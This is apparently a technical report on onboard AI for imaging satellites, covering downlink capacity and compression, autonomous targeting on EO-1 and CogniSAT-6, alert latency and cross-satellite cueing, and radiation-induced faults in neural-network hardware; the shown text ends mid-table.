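The main claim for FOOL is that a satellite using it could deliver more than 100 times as much imagery per pass as it could by sending uncompressed data. WorldView-3, a commercial imaging satellite that can send 90 GB per pass, could then deliver about 9 TB of original data. The hundredfold figure comes from a simulation based on laboratory measurements with small NVIDIA boards, and it assumes that the satellite always finishes compressing before the pass begins. Compared with lossless compression at 2 to 1, the advantage would be about 50-fold.

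A hundredfold reduction leaves about a quarter of a bit for each pixel of an ordinary colour image. The evidence that this loses nothing important comes from detectors that scored between 35 and 65 percent on their tasks, and a detector that already misses many small objects can't show whether the compression removed them. The tests also used only 8-bit red, green and blue, so they don't show how compression affects the infrared bands that the wildfire model needed.

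Furutanpey and colleagues avoided using generative models to reconstruct images, since an expert directing disaster relief has to trust that the software hasn't invented anything. However, they suggest that when the link is still too full, a satellite could drop tiles that a generative model might be able to fill in, which would bring back the risk of invented detail.

A satellite can combine the two approaches. *Tackling the Satellite Downlink Bottleneck with Federated Onboard Learning of Image Compression* (2024) proposes sending heavily compressed previews of all images so that people on the ground can choose which ones they want in lossless form. The satellite does not decide what to delete until someone has seen a preview, but the full image arrives at least one pass later.

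### Faster links, more stations and relays

Large missions such as NISAR already send far more than 96 GB a day by radio, and the 2025 design for Landsat Next included a link nearly seven times as fast as the current one.

Laser links are much faster still. In 2023, TBIRD, a NASA experiment on a CubeSat, transmitted to the ground at 200 Gbit/s. At that rate, sending the whole 96 GB budget would take about four seconds. Clouds block the beam, so an operator needs several stations in places with clear skies or has to accept missed passes. TBIRD also used only one satellite and one station, so it didn't provide the same service as a commercial radio network with stations around the world.

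More ground stations let a satellite send more data, more often. Doubling the passes from 8 to 16 a day doubles the daily volume from 96 GB to 192 GB and, if the passes are evenly spaced, cuts the gap between them from three hours to an hour and a half. A constellation needs more antennas as well as more sites. Furutanpey and colleagues calculate that at most 16 satellites, following one another at an altitude of 790 km, can use one station at the North Pole without two being in view at once. They list building, maintenance and radio licences as significant costs.

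Some published arguments for a downlink shortage are too pessimistic. Furutanpey and colleagues estimate that a camera like Sentinel-2's, taking five images between passes, would produce 410 GB, more than four times what WorldView-3 can send. But five images of the size they give (293 km square, with 10 m pixels and four 12-bit bands) would total about 26 GB, which would fit easily into one pass.

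Relay satellites reduce the wait for a pass over a ground station. The European Data Relay System has carried Sentinel data since 2016. An imaging satellite sends its data by laser, at up to 1.8 Gbit/s, to a relay satellite in geostationary orbit, which always has its ground station in view. A 1.3 GB scene takes about six seconds to send at that rate. Slower relays are enough for short messages, such as the ship lists from CogniSAT-6.

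Du and colleagues object that links between satellites speed up delivery without adding capacity, since the same constellation still has to send every image to the ground. This is true if imaging satellites pass data among themselves, but a separate communications network adds the capacity of its own ground links to the operator's.

### The daily budget with a link ten times faster

The table shows the original example (200 Mbit/s, eight passes of 480 seconds, 1.3 GB scenes) recalculated with each improvement. The lossless compression ratio is 2.1 to 1.

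| Change | Sent per day | Scenes per day | Longest gap between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 GB | 74 | 3 hours |
| Lossless compression | 96 GB | 155 | 3 hours |
| Twice as many passes | 192 GB | 148 | 1.5 hours |
| Link ten times faster | 960 GB | 738 | 3 hours |
| Faster link and lossless compression | 960 GB | 1,550 | 3 hours |

With the faster link, a satellite with Landsat 9's workload could send down almost all of its images, and with lossless compression as well, it would use only half of the link's capacity. This satellite would then not need onboard analysis to reduce its data volume.

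The downlink shortage remains for cameras that record much more data. Landsat Next would record nearly 6 TB a day, so a link carrying 960 GB a day would send down about a sixth of its data, or about half with 3-to-1 compression. New cameras can also use up a faster link quickly, because making pixels a third as wide multiplies the data by nine.

A faster link cuts the time to transmit a scene from 52 seconds to 5, but a picture taken just after a pass still waits three hours for the next one. The faster link therefore weakens the argument for onboard processing based on data volume, but an operator also needs a relay to weaken the argument based on waiting time.

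### The case for sending everything

With a fast link, the best argument against onboard filtering is that it adds risk without any benefit. On the day with 1,000 images, 600 of them cloudy, the satellite in the last row of the table can send all 1,000. If it runs the cloud filter from the earlier example anyway, it loses 4 good images to save capacity it didn't need.

Complete images can also be used for purposes nobody planned. Researchers can run newer models on archived images and use the images to correct a detector's mistakes. Unlike a ship detector, a faster link helps all users of the imagery and doesn't need retraining when the camera or season changes.

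### The case for deciding on board

One argument for onboard analysis is that operators can upload a model to a satellite already in orbit if it has a suitable processor, but they can't add a new laser terminal to it. Du and colleagues put the cost of building and launching a satellite at tens of millions of dollars, so making better use of existing ones is valuable.

Onboard analysis can also save energy. If the radio draws 50 W, sending one 1.3 GB scene at 200 Mbit/s takes about 2,600 joules. Running the ship detector takes 170 joules and sending the crops about 75, which together is less than a tenth of the energy for sending the full scene. With the same antennas, a radio ten times as fast needs about ten times the transmitting power, so the energy per scene stays roughly the same. Analysis saves energy only if the radio switches off early, however. Furutanpey and colleagues note that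 a satellite with a full queue transmits for the whole pass whatever it sends.

A faster link weakens the storage argument for selecting data on board. On the original link, a satellite recording 975 GB a day would add almost 900 GB to its backlog daily and fill a 4 TB recorder in under five days. With the faster link, it would need to hold only about 120 GB between passes. Storage remains a reason to select data on board for small satellites with little memory, and for cameras like Landsat Next's, which would record about 750 GB between passes.

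Of the arguments for onboard processing, faster response is the one that better links weaken least. CogniSAT-6 had 90 seconds to find the gaps in the clouds ahead and aim its camera at them. To do the same from the ground, an operator would need a relay in view at that moment, a fast connection in both directions and a computer ready to process the image. Even a 200 Gbit/s laser link would not help if the nearest station were half an orbit away.

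## Sending alerts sooner and choosing the next image on board

A faster link saves less than a minute per scene, and most of the delay between taking a picture and using it has other causes. The amount of that delay onboard analysis removes depends on whether the satellite has a relay for its messages and whether it can act on a result before flying past the target.

### Where the time goes

The satellite in the worked example passes a ground station every three hours, so a picture taken at a random moment waits an hour and a half on average for the next pass. Processing on the ground may then take up to three hours, which is ESA's limit for Landsat 8 scenes received at its own stations. The table compares this route with two ways of sending only an alert. It assumes that the picture goes to the front of the queue and that onboard analysis takes 1.5 minutes, the time Ubotica claims for an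 800 km² scene on CogniSAT-6.

| Step | Picture sent down | Alert sent at the next pass | Alert sent through a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis on board | None | 1.5 minutes, during the wait | 1.5 minutes |
| Average wait for a pass | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | None |
| Transmission | 52 seconds | Under a second | Seconds |
| Processing on the ground | Up to 3 hours | None | None |
| Total | About 4.5 hours | About 1.5 hours | A few minutes |

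Onboard analysis on its own saves the three hours of ground processing. An operator could get most of that saving by running a quick detector on the ground as soon as the raw data arrives. The onboard model would then save less than a minute of transmission time, unless the recorder held a long backlog that the alert could skip.

The relay removes the other hour and a half. *OrbitChain* gives data rates of 5 to 50 kbit/s for LoRa, a low-power radio that many satellites in low orbit carry, and up to 2 Mbit/s for faster links between satellites. A 200-byte alert takes about a third of a second at 5 kbit/s. A 1.3 GB scene would take 87 minutes of continuous transmission at 2 Mbit/s, and a radio that fast can draw 18 W while transmitting, more than twice the average power available to a small CubeSat's computer.

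The latencies in the table are measured from when the satellite takes the picture, but a fire may have been burning for hours by then. If one satellite passes over a forest once a day, a fire burns for 12 hours on average before the satellite can photograph it. Cutting the latency from 4.5 hours to a few minutes reduces the average time from ignition to alert from 16.5 hours to about 12. If 24 satellites pass over at hourly intervals, the same cut reduces it from 5 hours to a little over half an hour. Faster alerts therefore help the operator of a large constellation much more.

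To take a follow-up image, someone has to choose the target, schedule the image and send new commands at the next pass. In the example, the first result takes 4.5 hours to arrive. If planning takes another hour and the commands wait 1.5 hours for a pass, the satellite gets its new instructions after seven hours. Kacker (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy through Computer Vision and Onboard Planning*, points out that conditions can change between planning an image and taking it. A cloud forecast that was right when the operator chose the target may be wrong when the satellite gets there.

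Onboard software can take over deciding on, scheduling and commanding follow-up images, but it can't make the satellite return to the same place any sooner. EO-1 had to wait for another pass to take its follow-up images. JPL later developed a way for a satellite to react within a single overflight.

### The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on EO-1

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) to test new cameras. Its event-detecting software came later, in the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment that JPL ran from 2003. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how the software worked within tight limits. The satellite's second processor, which managed the data recorder, could spare about 4 million instructions a second. Like the satellite in the worked example, EO-1 had about eight ten-minute contacts with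 the ground each day.

Three programs ran in a loop. The classifiers read part of each new image and scored it for features such as fresh lava. When the score was high, a planner called CASPER requested another picture and worked out when the satellite could take it. An executor called SCL translated the plan into detailed commands and adjusted them if something went wrong. CASPER took tens of minutes and SCL took a few seconds.

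For example, people on the ground first put Mount Etna on a list of targets. CASPER scheduled an image, and EO-1 took it with Hyperion, a camera that recorded 220 narrow colour bands. If the classifier detected a fresh lava flow or an active vent, CASPER planned another image for a later overflight and the process repeated. If it detected no activity, the satellite did not send the image down, so a missed eruption meant losing both the image and the follow-up.

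CASPER built its plans by fixing conflicts one at a time. Suppose the plan includes a picture of a lake and a downlink, and a lava detection adds a picture that would overfill the recorder. This could easily happen, because each observation produced more than 20 gigabits (2.5 GB). The planner tries a fix, such as moving the new picture to after the downlink or removing the lake picture. If that creates a new conflict, perhaps over power, the planner works on that next, and it continues until no conflicts remain.

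A bad plan could have damaged a mission that cost over $100 million. The JPL team therefore wrote the satellite's safety rules into every layer of the software where they could, so that the executor or the satellite's original fault protection could catch an error in the planner. They also kept the experiment off the main processor.

### Finding eruptions, floods and ice

The classifiers used only 12 of Hyperion's 220 bands, and the satellite corrected the readings only for differences in the sensitivity of its detectors. Most of the early classifiers were rules that scientists worked out by inspecting images. The one for volcanoes looked for the infrared peaks that hot rock produces. An active area usually covered 5 to 30 pixels in an image of 256 by 1,024. By sending only those pixels, in a few important bands, the satellite could reduce the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

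The flood classifier used the brightness of several bands to separate water from land, then compared the amount of water with that in an earlier image of the same place. It treated a large increase as a flood. The planner could then schedule images of neighbouring areas on later orbits to see how far the flood reached. The team used the software's data to follow a rare monsoon flood on the Diamantina River in Australia.

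For ice, a classifier from Arizona State University used six bands to label each pixel as snow, water, ice or land. The software then calculated the frozen share of a lake:

frozen share = ice pixels ÷ (ice pixels + water pixels)

If a lake has 900 ice pixels and 100 water pixels in one image, and 300 and 700 in the next, the ice share has fallen from 90 to 30 percent, and the software reports a thaw. Because the software divides by the visible lake surface, a cloud over half the lake doesn't look like melting ice, provided the classifier doesn't mistake the cloud for ice or snow. The team used this method on Round Lake in Minnesota, and used the same classifier to track the break-up of sea ice.

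The team also tried support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes from labelled examples. These classifiers did as well as the scientists' rules or better. The rules had taken experts a lot of time to write, so the main attraction of machine learning was that it could produce a new classifier with less effort.

In later experiments, EO-1 summarised the spectra in a whole image on board. The summaries were under 50 KB, about 50,000 times smaller than a full observation, and reached the ground within 6 hours instead of a few days. Computing probably took up much of that time. According to NASA JPL, one such analysis, which estimates the mixture of materials in each pixel, took hours on EO-1, whereas a neural network on a modern AI chip can process an image in tens of seconds. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) date the onboard analysis on EO-1 to 2004–2017 in *Multi-Asset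 New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration*.

EO-1's orbit limited when it could take follow-up pictures. Its ground track repeated every 16 days, but by looking slightly to one side, the satellite could see a given place at least ten times in that period, or about once every 38 hours. Half of these opportunities were at night. Deciding on board therefore gained an extra picture only if deciding on the ground would have missed the next opportunity, as it usually would if it took a few days.

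### How far ahead a satellite can look

Dynamic Targeting, the look-ahead method that JPL tested on CogniSAT-6, avoids the wait for another overflight. The time available to analyse the forward image and aim the camera depends only on the satellite's altitude and how far ahead the camera looks.

On a flat Earth, a camera at 500 km tilted 45 degrees forward from straight down would see a point 500 km ahead. The real Earth curves away, so the point is a little farther. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), h the altitude and θ the tilt, then:

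sin i = (R + h) ÷ R × sin θ

angle to fly = i − θ

time = (i − θ) ÷ 360° × orbital period

Here i is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical at the ground. For a tilt of 45 degrees, sin i is 1.078 × 0.707, or 0.763, which makes i 49.7 degrees. The satellite has to fly 4.7 degrees around the Earth to be overhead. At 500 km an orbit takes about 94.5 minutes, or 15.75 seconds per degree, so the satellite gets there in 74 seconds.

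| Forward tilt | Distance ahead | Time until overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 430 km | 61 s |
| 45° | 520 km | 74 s |
| 50° | 635 km | 90 s |

These times match the 60, 74 and 90 seconds that *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) gives for the three angles. NASA JPL elsewhere gives 30 to 60 seconds for a tilt of 45 to 50 degrees. That can't be the full flying time, but it may be the time left for analysis and aiming after the camera has delivered its picture.

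A higher orbit gives more time, about 110 seconds at 700 km with a 45-degree tilt. Tilting the camera further also gives more time, but the image loses detail. From a 500 km orbit, a camera tilted 50 degrees is about 830 km from the ground it sees and views it at a slant, so a pixel that covers 5 by 5 m straight down covers roughly 8 by 15 m. That is enough detail to find a bank of cloud, but it gives a model much less to use in detecting a small fire.

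### From a forward look to an aimed picture

CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it has to turn its whole body forward for the first picture and back again for the second. Before the flight, people on the ground prepare a table that links each strip of the forward picture to a sideways roll of the satellite. The sequence is then:

1. The satellite tilts forward 40 to 50 degrees and takes a picture.
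2. It starts to tilt back while the computer is still analysing that picture.
3. A neural network marks the cloudy pixels.
4. Software averages the marked pixels along the direction of flight, which leaves one row of numbers showing how cloudy each strip of ground is from left to right.
5. It slides a window as wide as the final picture along the row and picks the position with the least cloud.
6. It looks up the matching roll angle, and the satellite rolls and takes the final picture.

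*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), written before the flight, allows six seconds for the analysis that computes a roll angle from the image.

Suppose the row has nine strips with 20, 0, 10, 60, 90, 100, 80, 70 and 50 percent cloud, and the final picture covers three strips. A camera pointing straight down would photograph the middle three, which average 83 percent cloud. The software would pick the left three, which average 10 percent.

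This averaging discards the position of the cloud along the track. A strip that is clear for its first half and overcast for its second gets the same score as one with small clouds everywhere, although a well-timed picture could catch the clear half. The method also picks the least cloudy window even if every window is overcast. JPL also describes having the satellite cancel the picture if the scene ahead is cloudy, which saves storage for another target. This requires a threshold as well as a ranking, and a wrong cancellation leaves the satellite without a picture, whereas it still gets one if it picks the wrong window.

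The Earth also turns while the satellite is flying towards the target. At the equator the ground moves east at about 465 m a second, or 42 km in 90 seconds. If CogniSAT-6's 800 km² scene were square, it would be 28 km wide, so without a correction for the rotation the satellite could miss the chosen area completely. The team calculates this correction in advance from the orbit and the latitude and includes it in the table of roll angles. At the equator the correction is almost 5 degrees.

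### What the flight tests measured

The first flight of Dynamic Targeting took place in mid-July 2025. Papers written that spring gave the planned date, May 2025. The earliest picture the team has published was taken over Brazil on 17 July, and JPL announced the flight on 24 July. By 29 August the team had run eight tests and was planning more for September.

The main measurement was how long the satellite took to swing back from its forward view, which was 60 to 70 seconds in a test over the Democratic Republic of Congo on 1 August. A 50-degree tilt allows 90 seconds, leaving 20 to 30 seconds to spare. The team concluded that a 45-degree tilt should also be feasible. It would leave only 4 to 14 seconds for the satellite to stop shaking, but the forward image would be less distorted and the clouds would have less time to move.

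Turning takes so much longer than the analysis that a faster AI chip would hardly help. A separate forward-looking camera would help much more, because the satellite would not have to turn back after looking ahead. Chien and colleagues list a satellite with such a camera as a next step. Satellites that can turn quickly are also uncommon. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025), which studies aiming instruments at volcanic plumes, lists the rarity of agile sensors as a limit on the method.

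The tests also showed problems that the team had not met in normal operation. The camera records its colour bands one after another, and at a tilt of 50 degrees they no longer lined up, which spoiled the input to classifiers that used several bands. While working on a correction, the team switched to a classifier that uses a single broad band, much like a black-and-white picture. Reading a full picture out of the camera can take minutes, which is acceptable on an ordinary pass but too slow here, so the satellite reads out only some of the pixels.

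Eight tests show that the sequence fits into the time available, but not how much less cloudy the pictures are than those from a satellite that always points straight down. To measure that, the team would need to compare the cloud cover in the chosen window with the cloud cover directly below on many overflights. The forward picture shows both areas, so a satellite could collect this evidence with little extra work.

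Ubotica's *From Passive Observation to Live Earth Intelligence* calls the CogniSAT-6 flight the first "operational deployment" of Dynamic Targeting on a CubeSat, but JPL called it a test, and Chien and colleagues list use on a science mission among the next steps. Japan's GOSAT-2, which measures greenhouse gases, already avoids clouds in routine operation. It uses a camera to find clouds ahead and points its main instrument at the gaps. CogniSAT-6 added a neural network for finding the clouds and a way to both look ahead and take the image with a single camera.

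### From clouds to storms, fires and plumes

After the cloud test, JPL planned to search for storms, using the same cloud detector with the opposite goal, and then for hot spots such as fires and volcanoes. The hot-spot search is harder on CogniSAT-6 because its camera records only visible and near-infrared light, up to 884 nanometres. JPL warns that without longer wavelengths, a heat detector can confuse fire with healthy vegetation, which also becomes much brighter just beyond visible red. Foulon and colleagues' wildfire model also needed shortwave infrared to find most of the fire pixels.

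A radar satellite could use the method to study deep convective ice storms, which are rare and short-lived. A wide sensor would look ahead for storms, and a narrow, powerful radar would then stay pointed at one for the six to eight minutes the satellite takes to fly past. The study of volcanic plumes found a very large gain in useful measurements when a good classifier aimed the instrument, but the developers still need a large collection of plume images to test such classifiers thoroughly.

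An imaging satellite could also look ahead using pictures broadcast by weather satellites in geostationary orbit, which watch the same side of the Earth all the time. It could then plan many minutes ahead instead of 90 seconds, without tilting. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026), also from JPL, studies planning with such data. But weather satellites see less detail, so small gaps between clouds would still need a closer look.

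CogniSAT-6 aims once, at an angle calculated beforehand on the ground, while *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft that continuously uses a model's output to steer. The team trained the model on board and had it find the Moon in a stream of images. They then smoothed the Moon's position from one image to the next with a Kalman filter (a standard way to combine noisy measurements) and turned the result into steering commands.

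Pointing accuracy varied widely across the five runs in January 2026. On 9 January, four of the five measures of accuracy were worse than on 6 January. The team then smoothed the steering commands over four seconds for the 10 January run. On 26 and 30 January, every measure was at least nine times better than in any of the three earlier runs. The team could make this progress because it could aim at the Moon repeatedly. A team tuning its software on eruptions would have far fewer chances to test it.

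### Scheduling a whole list of targets

Dynamic Targeting chooses where to point for a single image, within the area the satellite can reach. An onboard scheduler, such as CASPER on EO-1, handles the larger problem of deciding which of many requested images to take, and when, within limits on power, storage and turning speed.

SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reported a test of autonomous onboard scheduling on 5 November. Ubotica had listed this capability among the goals of CogniSAT-6 from the start. Ships are a reasonable first use because they can move before a plan made on the ground is uplinked. If a satellite finds a group of ships that have left an anchorage, an onboard scheduler can use the next overflight to search along their likely route.

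The demonstration is a company claim, and a buyer needs to know more than whether the scheduler can produce a valid plan. A more useful test would give the same requests to the onboard scheduler and to planners on the ground, then count the ships each plan captures. A scheduler on the ground has more computing power and access to every customer's requests, while the one on board has newer information. Which does better depends on how quickly the ships move and how often the satellite communicates with the ground.

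### Alert times reported so far

Ubotica says that alerts from CogniSAT-6 reach the ground in under ten minutes. It says the analysis takes 90 seconds, which leaves up to eight and a half minutes for everything else, including sending the message through a relay. The company doesn't say how many alerts the ten-minute figure covers or whether it is an average, a best case or a limit.

At 90 seconds per scene, the satellite can't search all the ground it flies over. It would cross a square scene of 800 km² in about four seconds, so analysing a scene takes over 20 times as long as flying over it. An operator has to choose in advance which scenes to search. The cloud detector in Dynamic Targeting is much faster, but it works on a reduced picture and only has to find the clearest strip.

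Novi Space's claim of 8 seconds for its ship detector on the International Space Station refers to the fastest first notice. SatNews also reported on 3 November 2026 that Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, had cut image delivery to seven minutes in a field demonstration in Ukraine. Vantor's customers received images they could check themselves in less time than Ubotica allows for a short message. Fast delivery alone is therefore not evidence that onboard analysis saved the time.

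None of these times is for a fire or a flood. The steps would be the same as for ships, but they could take longer. A ship alert needs a position and a size, but a firefighter also needs to know that the hot spot isn't a factory or a patch of sunlit sand, which may mean waiting for a second picture. For floods, people often need a map of the water's edge, which is much larger than 200 bytes. A one-bit mask of a 10-million-pixel scene takes up 1.25 MB before compression, which would take over half an hour to send at 5 kbit/s, though only 5 seconds at 2 Mbit/s.

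An operator who publishes an alert time should give separate times for the analysis, the wait for a link and the delivery to the user, and should also report the slowest cases. If nine alerts arrive in 5 minutes and a tenth takes three hours because no relay was available, the median is 5 minutes and the average is 22.5. A fire service couldn't tell from either number that one alert in ten comes too late.

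### One satellite cueing another

A single satellite has at most about 90 seconds to react to what it sees. If a second satellite follows ten minutes behind, the first can send it the position of a fire, and the second has ten minutes to turn. Engineers call this cross-cueing, or "tip and cue". The second satellite can also carry a different instrument, such as a thermal camera or one with finer pixels.

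The follower has to allow for the Earth's rotation. In ten minutes the ground at the equator moves about 280 km east, so a satellite on the same orbital path at an altitude of 500 km would have to look about 29 degrees to the side. Operators can reduce this angle by placing the follower on a slightly shifted path. The message is easy to send because a position and a time fit into a few dozen bytes.

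*Gray Jay Pathfinder* (2026) reports a working example from satellites that fly in formation. They detect radio signals from ships and aircraft, including those that broadcast identity and position, locate the sources, and then take infrared pictures of those places, all without a human operator. Radio detection and infrared imaging also partly check each other, because a false radio position is likely to produce a picture of empty sea. This check works only if the satellite sends down the picture along with the detection.

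JPL's FAME (Federated Autonomous MEasurement) project aims to coordinate imaging across satellites with different owners. Today a scientist who wants images from three companies has to send each one a separate request in its own format and wait for each reply. In FAME, the scientist would submit one request, and scheduling software would divide it among the operators. If a fault or cloud prevented one satellite from taking its image, the software would send the request to another. An alert from any satellite in the group could also trigger a request.

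FAME builds on analysis programs that had already run in orbit. By spring 2025, CogniSAT-6 had run neural networks for heat, cloud and surface water more than 36 times, and simpler spectral methods more than 90 times, according to Chien and colleagues' slides on the project. These counts do not measure accuracy.

The rest of FAME is mostly still planned, and its dates have changed. NASA JPL, whose project began in summer 2025, gives targets of 7 spacecraft by spring 2026, 20 by late 2027 and, as a stretch goal, 60 by summer 2028. In an April company statement, *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL*, Byrne (2026) expects a start with six spacecraft in summer 2026. APSCC (2026), a satellite industry association, reports that flight demonstrations on Loft Orbital's satellites were to begin in June, with more satellites joining in 2027 and 2028. Boucher, on the Canadian news site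 SpaceQ, reports that the Canadian company Mission Control is taking part with software on a satellite launched in June 2025.

Byrne says the project will process thousands of automatic alerts and carry out hundreds of automatic tasking commands across more than 50 spacecraft in its second and third years. If "hundreds" means 500, that is about ten commands per spacecraft over two years. This would be enough to show that the system works between different operators, but it would be much weaker evidence of how often a false alarm diverts a satellite, because each operator would see only a few cases.

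A false alarm can disrupt more planned imaging in a network than on a single satellite. If one model mistakes a hot roof for a fire and its alert goes to four other satellites, all four may skip planned images to photograph the roof. The scheduler can reduce this loss by having one satellite check the alert before it diverts the rest, but this delays the full response if the fire is real.

### The cost of a wrong choice

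If a wrong output points the camera elsewhere, there is no stored image of the missed event that anyone can go back to. By the satellite's next pass, the eruption may have ended or the flood drained away.

The value of diverting the camera depends on the precision of the detector. Suppose a satellite has a picture of farmland planned and could photograph a suspected fire instead. On average, switching pays if:

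precision × value of a real fire picture > value of the planned picture

The fire model in the first worked example has 75 percent precision, so a fire picture only has to be worth a third more than the farmland picture. When fires are ten times rarer, precision falls to about 22 percent, and the fire picture has to be worth four and a half times as much. A setting that works well in the fire season may therefore waste pictures for the rest of the year. The rule also gives an unconfirmed alert no value, although a picture that rules out a fire may save someone a journey.

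Missed events are also a problem, but they leave the satellite's schedule unchanged. For example, it photographs farmland as planned, and the image doesn't show a fire 50 km away. People can find these misses only with data from another source, such as a different satellite or reports from the ground.

False alarms are easier to find if the satellite keeps the data it used to make the decision. CogniSAT-6 uses a coarse forward picture that shows the area the camera turned away from. Sending it down with the final picture lets people see whether the model mistook snow for cloud and aimed at the wrong strip, but they can't recover the overhead view the satellite missed. Operators can reduce the risk by limiting which planned pictures the model may replace, allowing it to give up a routine image of farmland but not one that a customer needs on a particular day.

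## Radiation and hardware faults during inference

A single fast particle can disturb the computer that decides whether a satellite deletes an image, sends an alert or turns its camera. Manufacturers test for this before launch and sell computers as "flight-qualified", but the term covers less than it seems to.

### What flight qualification covers

A flight-qualified part has passed tests for launch vibration, vacuum, extreme temperatures and radiation. Qualified software starts, finishes on time and returns its output in the specified form. Space Daily describes a radiation test of the S-A2300, a space computer built around an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin. Engineers exposed the running computer to 10 krad (100 joules of absorbed radiation per kilogram) while they checked its storage, start-up, network connections and processors under heavy load, and it passed every check. None of these hardware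 and software tests compares a model's answer with what an image shows.

A radiation-qualified chip can run a detector without faults, and the detector can still miss most of its targets. Dunne (2022), in *CCN1 Space Qualification and Reference Design for Myriad 2 Video Processor*, reports to ESA on radiation tests of the Myriad 2, the chip that ran CloudScout on PhiSat-1, and on a gas-flare detector that the team trained to run on it. The detector found only about three in ten flares, partly because the satellite's camera did not record shortwave infrared.

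### Total dose and single particles

Total ionizing dose is the energy that radiation deposits in a chip over its lifetime, which gradually degrades the transistors until the chip fails. Xapsos (2023) defines a single-event effect as any measurable effect of one particle on a circuit. The particle may flip a bit in memory (an upset), freeze the chip until it is restarted (a functional interrupt), or cause a latch-up, a kind of short circuit that can destroy the chip unless the power is cut quickly. Shielding reduces the dose, but its weight limits how much a satellite can carry.

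*Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on the camera computer of the small satellite SpIRIT, identifies the poles and the South Atlantic Anomaly as parts of an orbit where single-event effects are more likely. The anomaly is the region where the Earth's radiation belts come closest to the ground. An operator could pause the model in these places, but would then have no onboard analysis over the polar regions and much of Brazil.

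Total radiation dose rarely limits a mission in low orbit. Behind 4 mm of aluminium, a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit typically absorbs less than 1 krad a year. The Myriad 2 reached 49 krad in testing, according to Dunne's slides, *Space Qualification and Reference Design for Myriad 2* (2022). Slater, Rutherford and colleagues reported a limit of 19 krad for a Jetson Orin AGX module in *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing* (2023). They tested the whole module because the voltage regulators and memory around a processor may be more sensitive than the processor itself.

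Chips designed to resist radiation can be "up to two decades behind" commercial ones, Dunne told SmallSat News (2020). Commercial chips are also much cheaper and quicker to obtain. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues note in *When Linux Meets Radiation* that SpaceX had put 32,000 Linux computers with commercial parts on its Starlink satellites by 2020. SpaceX runs three copies of the same process and compares them. ESA (2023) concluded from proton tests that the Myriad 2 chip was suitable for low Earth orbit.

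### What one flipped bit does

The damage from an upset depends on which bit flips and how the computer stores the number.

| Stored number | Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as an 8-bit integer | Lowest | 4 |
| 5, as an 8-bit integer | Top | −123 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | Lowest bit of the fraction | About 0.50000006 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5, in 32-bit floating point | Top bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

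A signed 8-bit integer stores 5 as 00000101. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes the value to 5 − 128 = −123. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, a fraction and an exponent, which sets the power of two. Flipping the exponent's top bit multiplies 0.5 by 2¹²⁸, and a weight that large outweighs everything else in the layer.

Quantization limits the damage from a bit flip, because an 8-bit weight can't change by more than 128 steps. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) lists experiments in which flipping one particular bit reduced a floating-point network's accuracy by more than 90 percent. Attackers needed to flip about 13 bits to ruin networks that used 8-bit or shorter integers. The attackers chose the most damaging bits, but radiation flips bits at random, so a typical flip does far less harm.

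An 8-bit network still uses 32-bit accumulators. Each output of a layer is a sum of many products of weights and inputs, and an accumulator holds the running total. A single product can't exceed 16,384, but flipping bit 20 of the accumulator changes the total by about a million, as much as 64 of the largest possible products.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, simulated an 8-bit accelerator to measure how bit flips affect classification. They classified an image without a fault, repeated the run with one bit flipped in a random register at a random moment, and compared the outputs. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the class. The table shows the worst results for the 32-bit registers.

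| Network | Images | Accuracy without faults | Flips that changed the class, worst register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network) | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet, adapted for colour | Small colour photographs | 70.8% | About 30% |

Jonckers and colleagues attribute the twelvefold difference between the two LeNet results to accuracy. When a network scores one class only slightly above another, a small error can change its answer. They changed the images as well as the accuracy, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. If they are right, radiation will most often change the answer on images that are already difficult, such as thin cloud over snow.

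An FPGA is also vulnerable in its configuration memory, which defines its circuits. A bit flip there can change the accelerator's circuits, and the fault persists until the memory is rewritten. Brown (2026), in *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, ran aircraft detectors for satellite images on a Versal, the chip family used in the wildfire and ship tests. Up to 9 percent of random flips in this memory caused a hang or a silent error, depending on the accelerator's settings and model size. Howe (2026), in *Radiation Effects on the AMD Versal Running an Automatic Modulation Classification Model*, found a rate of 8.05 percent for a network that classifies radio signals.

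All these percentages assume that a flip has already happened. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day in low orbit. At that rate, the wildfire U-Net's 150 KB of weights would have one flip in about four and a half years, CloudScout's 2.1 MB would have one in four months, and a 1.2 GB model would have almost five a day. Memory protection therefore matters much more for operators who move to foundation models or vision-language models.

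### Beam tests of chips that run models

To measure how a chip responds to radiation, engineers put it in a particle beam and divide the number of failures by the number of particles per square centimetre. This gives the chip's effective target area, called its cross section. Engineers often use 10 billion protons per square centimetre to represent six to ten years in the space station's orbit, so multiplying the cross section by 10 billion gives the expected number of failures from that exposure.

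| Chip and work | Failures that stop the work | Silent wrong outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2, mixed tests | About 10 | Not given on this scale | Dunne |
| Jetson TX2, arithmetic and graphics | 5 to 10 | Not given | Wyrwas |
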